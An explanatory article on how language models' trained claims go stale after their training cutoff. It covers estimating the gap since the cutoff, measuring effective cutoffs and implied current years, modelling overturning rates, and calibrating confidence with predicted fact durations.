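# How an AI model should treat its own claims that may have been overturned since training

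## What happens to a model's claims after training ends

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what should come next, one piece of a word at a time. The predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software adjusts the weights in small steps so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next word in a very large body of text. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, on publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text that software generated).

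A model holds a claim only in the sense that it will usually produce that claim when asked the relevant question. If thousands of pages give Canberra as the capital of Australia, training makes "Canberra" the likely answer to a question about that capital, but it doesn't add an entry to an internal list of claims. Claims about changing matters enter the weights in the same way, even though the present tense on a page refers to the day the page was written. If a reporter wrote "the trial is recruiting patients" in March, the model may repeat that sentence two years later to a reader who takes it to describe the current week.

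A model's weights stop changing when training ends. Developers go on to train newer versions, but the released version normally stays the same, so the knowledge in its weights does not follow later changes in the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the errors such models make, lists this as one cause of wrong answers. Anything newer has to reach the model as text that it reads along with the question.

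Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored access on July 1. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the model's training data ran only to January 2026, so it could not have learned about the suspension from training. Anthropic described these events in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. In the excerpt that Willison (2026) posted, the company adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

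### The cutoff and the gap

A model's training cutoff is the latest date its training data covers, according to its developer. The gap is the time between that cutoff and when someone asks the model a question. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, use the term temporal misalignment for this mismatch between a model trained on past data and a question about the present.

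The gap is never zero, because preparing a model for release takes time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, so the model was about two months behind when it went on sale. The gap then grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, when the gap will be about fourteen months.

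A model can stay in use for more than two years after its training data ends. Claude Haiku 4.5 has data up to July 2025, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, still shows it as active in late 2026, about sixteen months later. Claude Opus 3 had data up to August 2023 and stayed available on Anthropic's own platforms until January 5, 2026, about 28 months later. People can run models whose weights are free to download for as long as they like.

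Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* warns that a model's knowledge tends to be thin on recent topics. The effective cutoff, the date up to which testers can show that the model knows things, may therefore be earlier than the stated cutoff and may differ by subject.

### Claims that hold for a stretch of time

How much harm a gap does depends on the claim. Some claims are so unlikely to become false that there is no need to plan for it, but many are true only between two dates. "The last Summer Olympics took place in Athens", an example from Zhang and Choi, was true for four years. "Tom Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true from January 2015 until Josh Shapiro took office in January 2023. People writing while such a claim is true usually don't know when it will stop being true.

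This gives a simple test for whether a fact has changed since a model's training, which Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, put in roughly this form. Write $a(q, t)$ for the correct answer to question $q$ at time $t$. For a model with cutoff $\tau$, the fact has changed if

$$a(q, \tau) \neq a(q, t_{\text{now}}).$$

Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in September 2022 and Shapiro is governor now, so this fact has changed for a model with a cutoff of September 2022. It has not changed for a model with a cutoff of September 2023, when Shapiro was already governor. The test therefore applies to a fact and a cutoff together, and it doesn't depend on the model's actual output. It compares only the correct answer at the cutoff with the correct answer now. If an official loses office and wins it back in between, the test counts the fact as unchanged, which seems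 right for most purposes because the old answer is correct again.

A claim that something is unproved can stop being correct even though the mathematics hasn't changed. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true now, it was true in 1859, and only its status has changed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians reported the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed all the steps. So the sentence "the Riemann hypothesis is unproved" was true for 167 years and then became false.

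Medical findings are similar. Whether a drug helps patients doesn't change, but the evidence can. For claims like these, the correct answer at a given date has to mean the best answer a well-informed person could have given then. An overturned claim is one that was true, or was the best available view, when people wrote the training data, and no longer is. A stable claim is one with a negligible chance of being overturned during the gap.

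### Four ways for a claim to lapse

Claims become outdated for different reasons, and some kinds of text contain more signs of this than others. The table gives an example claim for each of four kinds of change, plus a stable claim for comparison.

| Example claim | Kind | Warning in the training text | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P versus NP is unsolved" | Question recorded as open | "unsolved" | A proof, at any time or never |
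| "A Phase 3 trial of this drug is under way" | Event recorded as pending | "under way" | The end of the trial, more or less on schedule |
| "A review found too little evidence" | Provisional finding | "too little evidence" | New studies, if anyone runs them |
| "A published paper showed X" | Settled claim that may later fall | None | A retraction, or better work that contradicts it |
| "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066" | Stable claim | None | Practically nothing |

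P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026), Lance Fortnow gave the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying all the groups. Fortnow still treated the question as open, and called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

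Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four models in the company's latest line-up. Text from before that date described both problems as famous and unsolved, in much the same words. By December that description was still true of one problem but no longer true of the other. The older text could not have shown which one would change, because open questions aren't resolved on a schedule.

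A pending event has at least a rough end date. For example, a Phase 3 trial is the large, late test of a drug in patients that normally comes before a regulator decides whether to approve it, and the people running it generally publish the date they expect it to end. If enough time has passed, "under way" is almost certainly wrong, and the model can work that out from the dates alone. But it can't work out the result, which is usually what the reader wanted.

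A provisional finding is a result whose own source marks it as unsettled, such as an interim analysis, a preprint (a paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it), or a review that concludes there is too little evidence. The sentence "A 2023 review found too little evidence that the treatment works" will always be true of the review, but it can become outdated as an answer to whether the treatment works. A model that repeats it could then mislead somebody who is deciding whether to take the treatment.

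A claim that "a published paper showed X" can also be overturned after training, though the paper's confident text contains no hint of trouble. Years later, the journal may formally retract the paper, or a larger study may point the other way. Similarly, a higher court may overrule a decision that lawyers had relied on.

Training text about an open question, a pending event or a provisional finding contains a warning that the answer may change, and a model could in principle repeat that warning. The warning may be lost before it reaches the model, since a news story about a preprint can easily drop the word "preliminary". But a claim in a paper that a journal will later retract reads just as firmly as a textbook's date for the Battle of Hastings. To treat the two claims differently, a model needs something from outside the sentence, such as a newer document or a sense of how often claims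 of that kind are overturned.

### Two errors that pull against each other

A model can make two kinds of mistakes about claims that may have been overturned. It can give a stale answer, which repeats an overturned claim as if it were current. It can also add a needless flag. A flag is any wording that tells the reader a claim may be out of date, and it is needless if the claim still holds.

Suppose the Riemann hypothesis is settled between June and December 2026, while P versus NP remains open. In December, someone asks a model with a June 2026 cutoff and no web access for the status of both problems. If the model calls both unsolved without comment, its answer on the Riemann hypothesis is out of date. If it adds that a proof of either may have appeared since June, it avoids that error but includes a caveat about P versus NP that turns out to be unnecessary. Given the information the model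 had, that caveat was as reasonable as the one about the Riemann hypothesis.

Flagging more claims can reduce the number of unflagged stale answers but add needless flags, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers rest on overturned claims. If the model flags nothing, readers get 50 unflagged stale answers. If it flags everything, they get none, but they get 950 needless flags. A middle policy might flag only the claims whose training text contained a warning. If there are 200 of those, including 35 of the 50 overturned claims, then 15 stale answers remain unflagged and 165 flags are needless.

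Rules based on time have this problem too. Zhang and Choi propose lowering a model's confidence when the gap is longer than the fact is likely to stay true. If the model overestimates how long facts last, it will give stale answers, and if it underestimates this, it will doubt facts that still hold. Halving every estimate would reduce stale answers but increase needless doubt.

The trade-off tends to hold when a model changes its threshold for flagging claims without learning anything new about which ones have been overturned. Better estimates can reduce both errors at once. So can retrieval, which means fetching documents from the web or a database for the model to read before it answers. The harm from each error also depends on the situation. A patient who hears that a trial is still running, when it ended early because of harm, may be badly served. A pupil who hears that the date of the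 Battle of Hastings may have changed loses very little, but if every answer includes such a remark, the pupil can't tell which remarks matter.

### Stale answers and fabricated ones

People often call any confident false statement from a language model a hallucination. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, for example, uses the term for both fabricated facts and answers that were once accurate but are now outdated. The difference matters in practice, since a fabricated answer was never correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of three popular models that were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none of which gave the right title or year.

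A model can fix an outdated answer by adding the date when it was true. "As of September 2022, the governor of Pennsylvania was Tom Wolf" will stay true whoever holds the office now. Adding a date doesn't fix a fabricated answer, such as the title of a dissertation nobody wrote.

Stale answers and fabrications also have different causes. A model can give a stale answer even if it learned from accurate text and recalls that text correctly. Better recall of the training data would only make it repeat the old answer more reliably. It needs newer information, or at least some sense that time has passed. For fabrication, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the objectives of training would produce errors even if the training data contained none, so a later cutoff and cleaner text cannot solve the problem by themselves. Teaching a model to admit that it does not know is a more direct remedy,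 since a model that fabricates usually has little information to go on. This helps less with the question of who governs Pennsylvania, where the model has an answer and plenty of old text to support it. Retrieval can help with both problems, but the paper's analysis also covers models that search, so retrieval does not eliminate fabrication.

Suppose a scientist invented the data behind a paper, a model learned the finding, and the journal retracted the paper after the model's cutoff. This case is borderline because the finding was never true, but it still counts as an overturned claim because readers had good reason to accept the paper until the retraction. A model that repeats the finding is therefore giving a stale answer rather than fabricating one, and it needs the retraction notice to correct it.

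## Working out how much time has passed

To work out how much time has passed, a model needs to know when its knowledge ends and today's date. It can be wrong about both. Developers publish a training cutoff, but testers often find that a model's knowledge ends earlier, and a model asked for its own cutoff may give yet another date. Today's date isn't in the model's weights, and unless somebody supplies it, the model tends to answer as if its training had just ended, or had ended even earlier than it did.

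### Where a model's knowledge ends

Some developers acknowledge that a model's effective cutoff may differ from its training cutoff. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" next to the training cutoff, though both are June 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives March 2026 as that model's cutoff but warns that its knowledge of some domains may stop at January 2025. At the end of November 2026, that model's knowledge was therefore eight months old on some subjects and possibly 22 months old on others.

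Outside researchers have tried to measure the effective cutoff directly. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Low perplexity means good prediction. If a model predicts the 2020 version of an encyclopedia article better than the 2023 version, its information on that subject probably dates from around 2020.

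This method can give dates years before the stated cutoff. The training data of OLMo2-7B, a small open model, runs to December 2023, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used perplexity to estimate a cutoff of September 2018. Across 13 models, the average difference was 2.7 years. They count this as error, though it may partly reflect the training data. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Cheng and colleagues blamed outdated pages in web crawls and failures to remove duplicates. A model may have read the 2023 version of an article once and the 2018 version many times. This is a problem for overturned claims, because the old version will often have more copies than the correction.

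Measuring perplexity also requires access to a model's probabilities, which most companies don't give to outsiders. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models about dated events. Their 1,713 questions, such as when the actor Adan Canto died, came from news reports of 2021 to 2025, and nobody could have answered them reliably before the events. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders on a sample of 500 questions. The researchers then used an algorithm to look for dates when the average grade dropped abruptly.

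For xAI's Grok-4, the grades stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, close to the stated cutoff of November 2024. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, they dropped in September 2023, about ten months before the stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues also asked each model for its cutoff. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023 and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021. Of the 23 models they compared that had a stated cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than their developer did, and none gave a later one. A likely reason is that people keep writing about a month for years afterwards, so the training data has the least text about the last months before the cutoff.

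Some models' average grades dropped more than once. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024, which Pęzik and colleagues suggest may reflect separate phases of training. But the grades of at least eleven models from nine developers dropped in the second half of February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have finished a training phase in the same fortnight, so a change in the questions or in the web seems a better explanation for the February drops.

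Refusals complicate the measurement too, because a model that declines to answer gets a low grade even if it has the information. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. After they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They note that it may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

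### Comparing what models know with what they claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinDendro, a test that compares a model's answers with its claims about its own knowledge. It has 2,226 dated facts from 1999 to 2026, covering US economic statistics, the month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model picks the right value from a short list, such as four possible inflation rates for June 2023. In another, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value".

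Many of these figures barely change from month to month, so a model could do well by repeating the previous one. This works for 47% of the numerical facts, which Qian and colleagues excluded when they scored knowledge. "Unchanged" is the right answer for 78% of the months of interest-rate decisions, so they gave rises, cuts and holds equal weight. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 controlled facts. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy was above the midpoint between the guessing score and the model's own accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

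GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts. These percentages cover different sets of facts, so they aren't strictly comparable. Among the controlled facts that GPT-5 claimed not to know, it got 75% right for the period its knowledge covered and 33% for the period after. Its "I do not know" was therefore weak evidence that it lacked the information. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this, since picking Intel's closing price for January 2021 out of four options takes less knowledge than producing the number unaided.

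GPT-5 was wrong about many individual facts but right about where its knowledge ended. Both its accuracy and its claims of knowledge dropped off after the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff of September 2024. Meta's Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, did worse. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff of December 2023, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023.

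LLMLagBench puts the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge at September 2023, more than two years later than FinDendro does. The difference probably comes mostly from the subject matter. Hundreds of pages may report the same news event, while few give the average exchange rate for a particular month. Llama 3.3 also got only 43% of the controlled facts right overall, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and the exact quarter is uncertain. In medicine, too, knowledge can decline gradually towards the cutoff.

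A model does best to use the cutoff its developer states instead of guessing, and to assume that its detailed knowledge may end earlier. This only works if the developer gives it the right date. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone writing for the company explained that OpenAI added a sentence with the cutoff to GPT-4o mini's instructions, and that the model was more likely to make mistakes about the previous year's events without it. In another thread, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a user reported that GPT-5.4's hidden instructions gave the wrong cutoff and that the model wouldn't reliably state facts from after that date. Another user had gotten it to give news up to June 2025 without a web search.

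### What year it is now

A model has no clock, so it has to get today's date as text. On June 6, 2025, the developer tanaikech asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the current time with three different prompts (*Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, 2025). The answers had dates in May 2024, July 2024 and October 2023, all earlier than January 2025, the cutoff Google gives for the model's training data.

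Only some software adds the date automatically, so the same model can have the date in one program and lack it in another. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use. The model answered correctly, evidently because OpenAI had put the date in a prompt that users don't see. Open WebUI's *Temporal awareness* explains that this chat interface passes on no date unless a prompt contains a placeholder for it.

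Even a model that has the date may not use it consistently. Van Adrichem and colleagues, who work at Stanford University, compared two ways of finding a model's current year. They asked for the year in ten different wordings, which gives the stated year. They also gave models openings such as "In 2019 there" and looked at which verb was likely to come next. If the model treats 2019 as past, "was" and "were" are more likely than "is", "are" and "will". The implied year is the first year for which this stops being so:

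$$y^{*} = \min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future})\,\}.$$

In 13 models that had not yet been trained as chatbots, the implied current year differed from the year of the training cutoff by about ten months on average. Models seem to learn the current year from the tenses in ordinary text. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and verb tenses in samples of OLMo2's training data, they found much the same pattern as in the model.

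The year the model states comes from a later stage called supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on examples of good responses. Before this stage, the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 gave years that varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards it always gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model answered 2223.

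They then tried the usual remedy, a system prompt with the sentence "The current year is" followed by a year. They tested every year from 1900 to 2250 on a one-billion-parameter OLMo2 model whose fine-tuning had included prompts of this kind. The stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. So a model might correctly answer that it is 2026 and, in the next sentence, write that something "will" happen in 2025. Fine-tuning on shifted years didn't reliably change both years either. Editing the weights directly could change either year but left the other almost the same.

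The 1.7% figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. Most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while a real gap is usually a year or two. Van Adrichem and colleagues report eight target years in detail. The nearest one after the cutoff was 2029, and the implied year did move to 2029, but with a target of 2041 it landed on 2024. These results are very little evidence about gaps of normal length.

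The models were also small and open, with at most 27 billion parameters. Size alone didn't determine the results. The implied year matched the prompt in 53.3% of cases for the largest Qwen3.5 model, but in 25.6% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. The researchers did not test the large commercial models that most people use, which often write out their reasoning before they answer.

In a related test in FinDendro, Qian and colleagues told GPT-5, a commercial model, to answer as if it were the end of the month before the one in question. The share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. The date in the prompt changed how GPT-5 described its answers but had almost no effect on the answers themselves.

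Developers should still put the date in the prompt. This is easy to do, and without it a model can only guess the date. But a model that can repeat the date may not have applied it to everything it recalls. It would also be sensible for the model to subtract its cutoff from today's date, then check words such as "currently", "upcoming" and "will" in its draft answer against the result. Neither study tested whether this works.

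### Estimating the gap

A model can easily calculate the gap if it knows both its cutoff and the current date. Anthropic gives July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If someone asked that model a question on October 31, 2026, the gap would be 15 months. A trial due to finish in March 2026 should have finished by then.

If the model has its cutoff but no date, it can start from how models are normally used. Let $L$ be the lag between the cutoff and the release, and $S$ the model's time in service. If people ask questions at a steady rate, the average question comes halfway through that time, so the average gap is

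$$\bar{G} = L + \frac{S}{2}.$$

The table applies this to five models, using dates from Anthropic, OpenAI, and Pęzik and colleagues. The lag starts at the end of the cutoff month, and both the lag and the time in service are rounded to whole months. The retirement dates are for access through the companies' own platforms.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Retirement | Lag (months) | In service (months) | Average gap (months) |
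|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 6 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | August 2024 | January 2027 | 9 | 29 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 4 | 13 | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

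The average lag is about 6 months and the average time in service about 19, which gives an average gap of nearly 16 months. Models that stay in service longer answer more questions, and weighting the five models for this raises the average to about 17 months. Five models are a small sample, and the gap varies a lot even among them. It was two months on the day Sonnet 4.5 came out and will be 38 months when OpenAI shuts down this version of GPT-4o.

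The average gap is probably shorter for newer models. Paleka and colleagues noticed in 2025 that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and an Amazon Web Services page with the same title gives a launch date of September 8, about four months later. Claude Fable 5.2, which has a June 2026 cutoff and came out on November 9, had a similar lag. According to Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has announced the retirement of most of its models around a year after release, and it gives at least 60 days' notice. A four-month lag and 14 months in service would make the average gap 11 months.

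A reasonable default for a model without access to the date is therefore to assume that thirteen months have passed since its cutoff, which is about halfway between the two estimates. Downloadable models may need a longer default, since nobody can retire them. A date in the conversation can correct the guess. For example, if a user pastes in an email from October 2026, today is almost certainly no earlier than that. If the model also has to infer its cutoff, it should lean towards a later date than its first answer, because models tend to place their own cutoffs too early.

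Adding 13 months to Sonnet 4.5's cutoff of July 2025 gives August 2026. If a user had asked what year it was, "2026" would have been right for 11 of the model's 14 months in service and "2025" for the other three. The same rule does worse for GPT-4o, where it gives November 2024. The answer "2024" was right for only about five of that model's 29 months in service, though "2023", the year of its cutoff, was never right.

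For most claims, it makes little difference whether a model assumes that 11 or 16 months have passed since its training cutoff. Assuming that no time has passed is much worse, because it can lead the model to deny real events that a user mentions. Suppose a model learned of a clinical trial that was due to finish six months after its cutoff. If it assumes 13 months have passed, it can tell a patient that the trial has probably ended and that there may be results to look for, whereas if it assumes no time has passed, it may tell the patient to ask about enrolling.

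## Estimating the chance that a claim has been overturned

Once a model has estimated the gap, it can estimate how likely a claim is to have been overturned in that time. The simplest method also needs the overturning rate, which is the chance per year that a claim of a given kind stops being true.

### A constant rate

Suppose a claim is equally likely to lapse on any day, however long it has already held. Divide a gap of $t$ years into $n$ short intervals. If the overturning rate is $r$ per year, the claim has a chance of about $rt/n$ of lapsing in each interval, so its chance of surviving all of them is $(1 - rt/n)^n$. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches $\exp(-rt)$. The chance $P$ that the claim has lapsed by the end of the gap is therefore

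$$P = 1 - \exp(-rt).$$

When $rt$ is small, $P$ is almost equal to $rt$. A rate of 0.02 per year and a gap of six months give a probability of about 1%. Over longer gaps, $P$ grows more slowly because fewer claims are left to be overturned.

Some engineers instead use a half-life $h$, the time in which half the claims of a given kind are overturned. The rate is then $r = \ln 2 / h$. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) uses this form of the formula to judge whether a stored answer to a web question is fresh enough to reuse.

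Finding $r$ requires counting how many claims in a set have lapsed. The best-known data come from *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), a collection of questions whose answers depend on when or where somebody asks them. Many are real search queries from an older collection called Natural Questions. Three people judged whether each question's answer could change over time. Other workers then looked up the current and previous answers in Wikipedia, and the dates when each became true.

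In their 2023 paper, Zhang and Choi compared the 2018 and 2021 answers to 322 of the time-dependent questions. The answer had changed for 157 of them, or 49%. If the gap was three years, as they describe it, then

$$r = -\frac{\ln(1 - 157/322)}{3} \approx 0.22 \text{ per year}.$$

For a gap of six months, this gives $P = 1 - \exp(-0.22 \times 0.5)$, or about 10%. For the default gap of 13 months, it gives about 21%.

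Three years is probably too long. The study's 2018 and 2021 copies of Wikipedia date from December 2018 and February 2021, so they are only 2.2 years apart. Using 2.2 years would raise the rate to 0.31 and the six-month figure to 14%.

Both rates are far too high for questions in general, because the researchers chose questions whose answers change. Only around 15% of Natural Questions depend on time, according to Zhang and Choi. To find more time-dependent questions, they sampled heavily from those with answers in Wikipedia tables, since 42% of those were time-dependent, compared with 11% of questions with answers in ordinary paragraphs. If tables of sports records and television seasons also change faster than other text, this sampling raised the rate further.

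Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, used a trained classifier to estimate the share of questions in six common datasets whose answers can change. The share was 18% for Natural Questions and about 10% on average. Suppose 15% of questions have a 10% chance of their answer changing within six months, and the rest have none. The answer to a question picked at random then has about a 1.5% chance of changing within six months, and about a 3% chance within 13 months.

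People may ask chatbots about changing matters more than 3% of the time. Pletenev and colleagues gathered real questions from users of an AI chat assistant, and most had answers that could change, so the researchers had to generate 1,449 questions with stable answers to balance the set. They had filtered the user questions for variety, so this doesn't measure ordinary chatbot traffic, but it is a reason to treat 3% as a low estimate.

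### Where a constant rate fails

Many claims stop being true on a known date. Pennsylvania's constitution barred Governor Tom Wolf from a third consecutive term, and the date of the handover was public. If someone asked a model with a September 2022 cutoff about the governor in March 2023, the chance that the answer had changed was therefore close to 100%. The formula would give only 6%, because Wolf's eight years in office suggest a rate of one change in eight years, or 0.125 per year. Two years earlier, in the middle of Wolf's second term, there would have been almost no chance of a change over the same six months.

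A model can handle this by treating the scheduled date separately. If the date falls within the gap, and the event has a probability $q$ of changing the answer, then

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)\exp(-rt),$$

where $r$ now covers only unscheduled changes, such as a death or resignation. Take invented values of 0.03 for $r$ and 0.4 for $q$. Over 13 months, the chance that an office has changed hands is 3% without an election and 42% with one. For the claim that a clinical trial is under way, $q$ is close to 1 once the planned end date has passed.

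The pace of change can also vary for a single question. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. They marked 28% as having answers whose pace of change depends on circumstances. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table may change several times a day during the Games and then stay the same for years. Language models assigned the labels, though graduate students who checked a sample agreed with 76% of the classes.

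Piryani and colleagues also asked six open models to pick the right class. The best, Google's Gemma 3, was right 52% of the time and within one class 79% of the time, so it could roughly estimate how fast most answers change. It did much worse when the pace depended on circumstances. Given the same question with two descriptions of the circumstances, each calling for a different class, it got both right in only 15% of cases.

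Past rates of change are a poor guide when a whole field speeds up. Zhang and Choi give the example of the world's tallest building, which is surpassed more often as technology advances faster. Someone judging only by how long the Riemann hypothesis had been open would have put the chance of a proof in 2026 below 1%, but proof-checkers confirmed one that November, as Williams reported.

### How long medical reviews last

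A systematic review combines the results of all the trials reviewers can find on a medical question. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 such reviews from 1995 to 2005 and looked for newer evidence that would justify an update. They used survival analysis, a set of methods for studying how long something takes to happen, including cases where it hasn't happened yet.

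They counted two kinds of signal. One was a numerical change, in which a main result gained or lost statistical significance or the size of an effect changed by at least half. The other was a change in what experts wrote about the treatment, such as a new harm or an important caveat. Signals appeared for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median time until a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6).

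A half-life of 5.5 years corresponds to a constant rate of 0.126 per year. The table compares that rate with the actual results.

| Time since publication | Reviews without a signal | Constant rate of 0.126 |
|---|---|---|
| At publication | 93% | 100% |
| 1 year | 85% | 88% |
| 2 years | 77% | 78% |
| 5.5 years | 50% | 50% |

The constant rate fits well after the first year. Its main error is at the start, because 7% of the reviews were already out of date when they appeared. A model that learned of a newly published review just before its cutoff may therefore have learned an outdated conclusion. The date when reviewers stopped searching for trials is a better starting point than the publication date, which comes some time later. Only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year of the end of the search, and 11% within two years.

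Among the reviews that were current at publication, about 9% went out of date in each of the first two years, and about 12% per year after that. With only 100 reviews, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The average also combines reviews that went out of date at very different rates. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, and reviews whose original trials disagreed with one another did so at about twice the rate of those whose trials agreed. A model could use both facts in its estimate, since a review normally reports how closely its trials agreed.

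A signal for an update may reflect only a new caveat that leaves the main conclusion standing. The share of medical questions whose verdict changes must therefore be smaller than 0.126, so that figure is best read as an upper estimate for overturned conclusions.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

A rate for a whole group treats every claim in it alike. In 2023 Zhang and Choi tried to have a program read each statement and predict how long it would stay true, a task they called fact duration prediction. For a statement that named a judge on the television show *Asia's Got Talent*, the answer was two years.

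They trained their programs on two large sources that contain durations without anyone having to label them by hand:

- TimeQA has facts from Wikidata, a public database, with the dates when they held. It covers 70 kinds of relation, such as where a person lived. The duration runs from the start of one answer to the start of the next.
- TimePre has extracts from CNN and Daily Mail articles that mention a length of time, such as a report that a goalkeeper had signed a new 12-month contract.

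Zhang and Choi added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement, then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict how long the fact would last. One version predicted a single duration, and another divided its probability among 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. Training on TimeQA alone gave much better results on the search questions than training on TimePre alone, probably because the facts in TimeQA last about as long as those in the search questions.

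The programs came within three years of the true duration for 65% of the SituatedQA facts, compared with 11% for a program that always guessed the average. Large errors were still common, and the best version was off by about eight years on average, compared with ten to eleven years for the program that guessed the average.

The predictions then feed the rule of lowering a model's confidence when the gap, $m$, is longer than the predicted duration, $d$. With a single predicted duration, the rule sets confidence to zero as soon as the gap exceeds it. With a range of possible durations, it multiplies the original confidence $c$ by the probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the gap:

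$$c_m = c \sum_{d \geq m} P(d).$$

If a model is 80% confident in a fact as of training, and the fact has a 60% chance of still being true, the adjusted confidence is 48%. The 60% corresponds to $\exp(-rt)$ in the constant-rate formula, but here each fact has its own survival curve.

Zhang and Choi judged the result mainly by calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. To measure the expected calibration error, they sorted the answers by confidence, split them into ten groups of equal size, and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy:

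$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} \left|\,\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\right|.$$

One study tested two question-answering models trained on answers from 2018. T5 answers from its weights, while DPR looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Both models' accuracy fell from over 35% to about 17% when they were scored against 2021 answers. The table shows their calibration error under different adjustments.

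| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Predicted durations | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Zhang and Choi describe the improvement as a cut of 50 to 60%, but the figures in the table work out to 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. Another way of using the predicted durations cut DPR's error by 59% but T5's by only 36%.

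Much of the improvement came from lowering confidence overall. Lowering every answer's confidence by the same amount, with the same total reduction, achieved 63% of the gain for T5 and 88% for DPR without distinguishing facts that had changed from facts that hadn't. The predicted durations also helped, but a lower calibration error is weak evidence that a model can doubt the right claims. T5 also became no better at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

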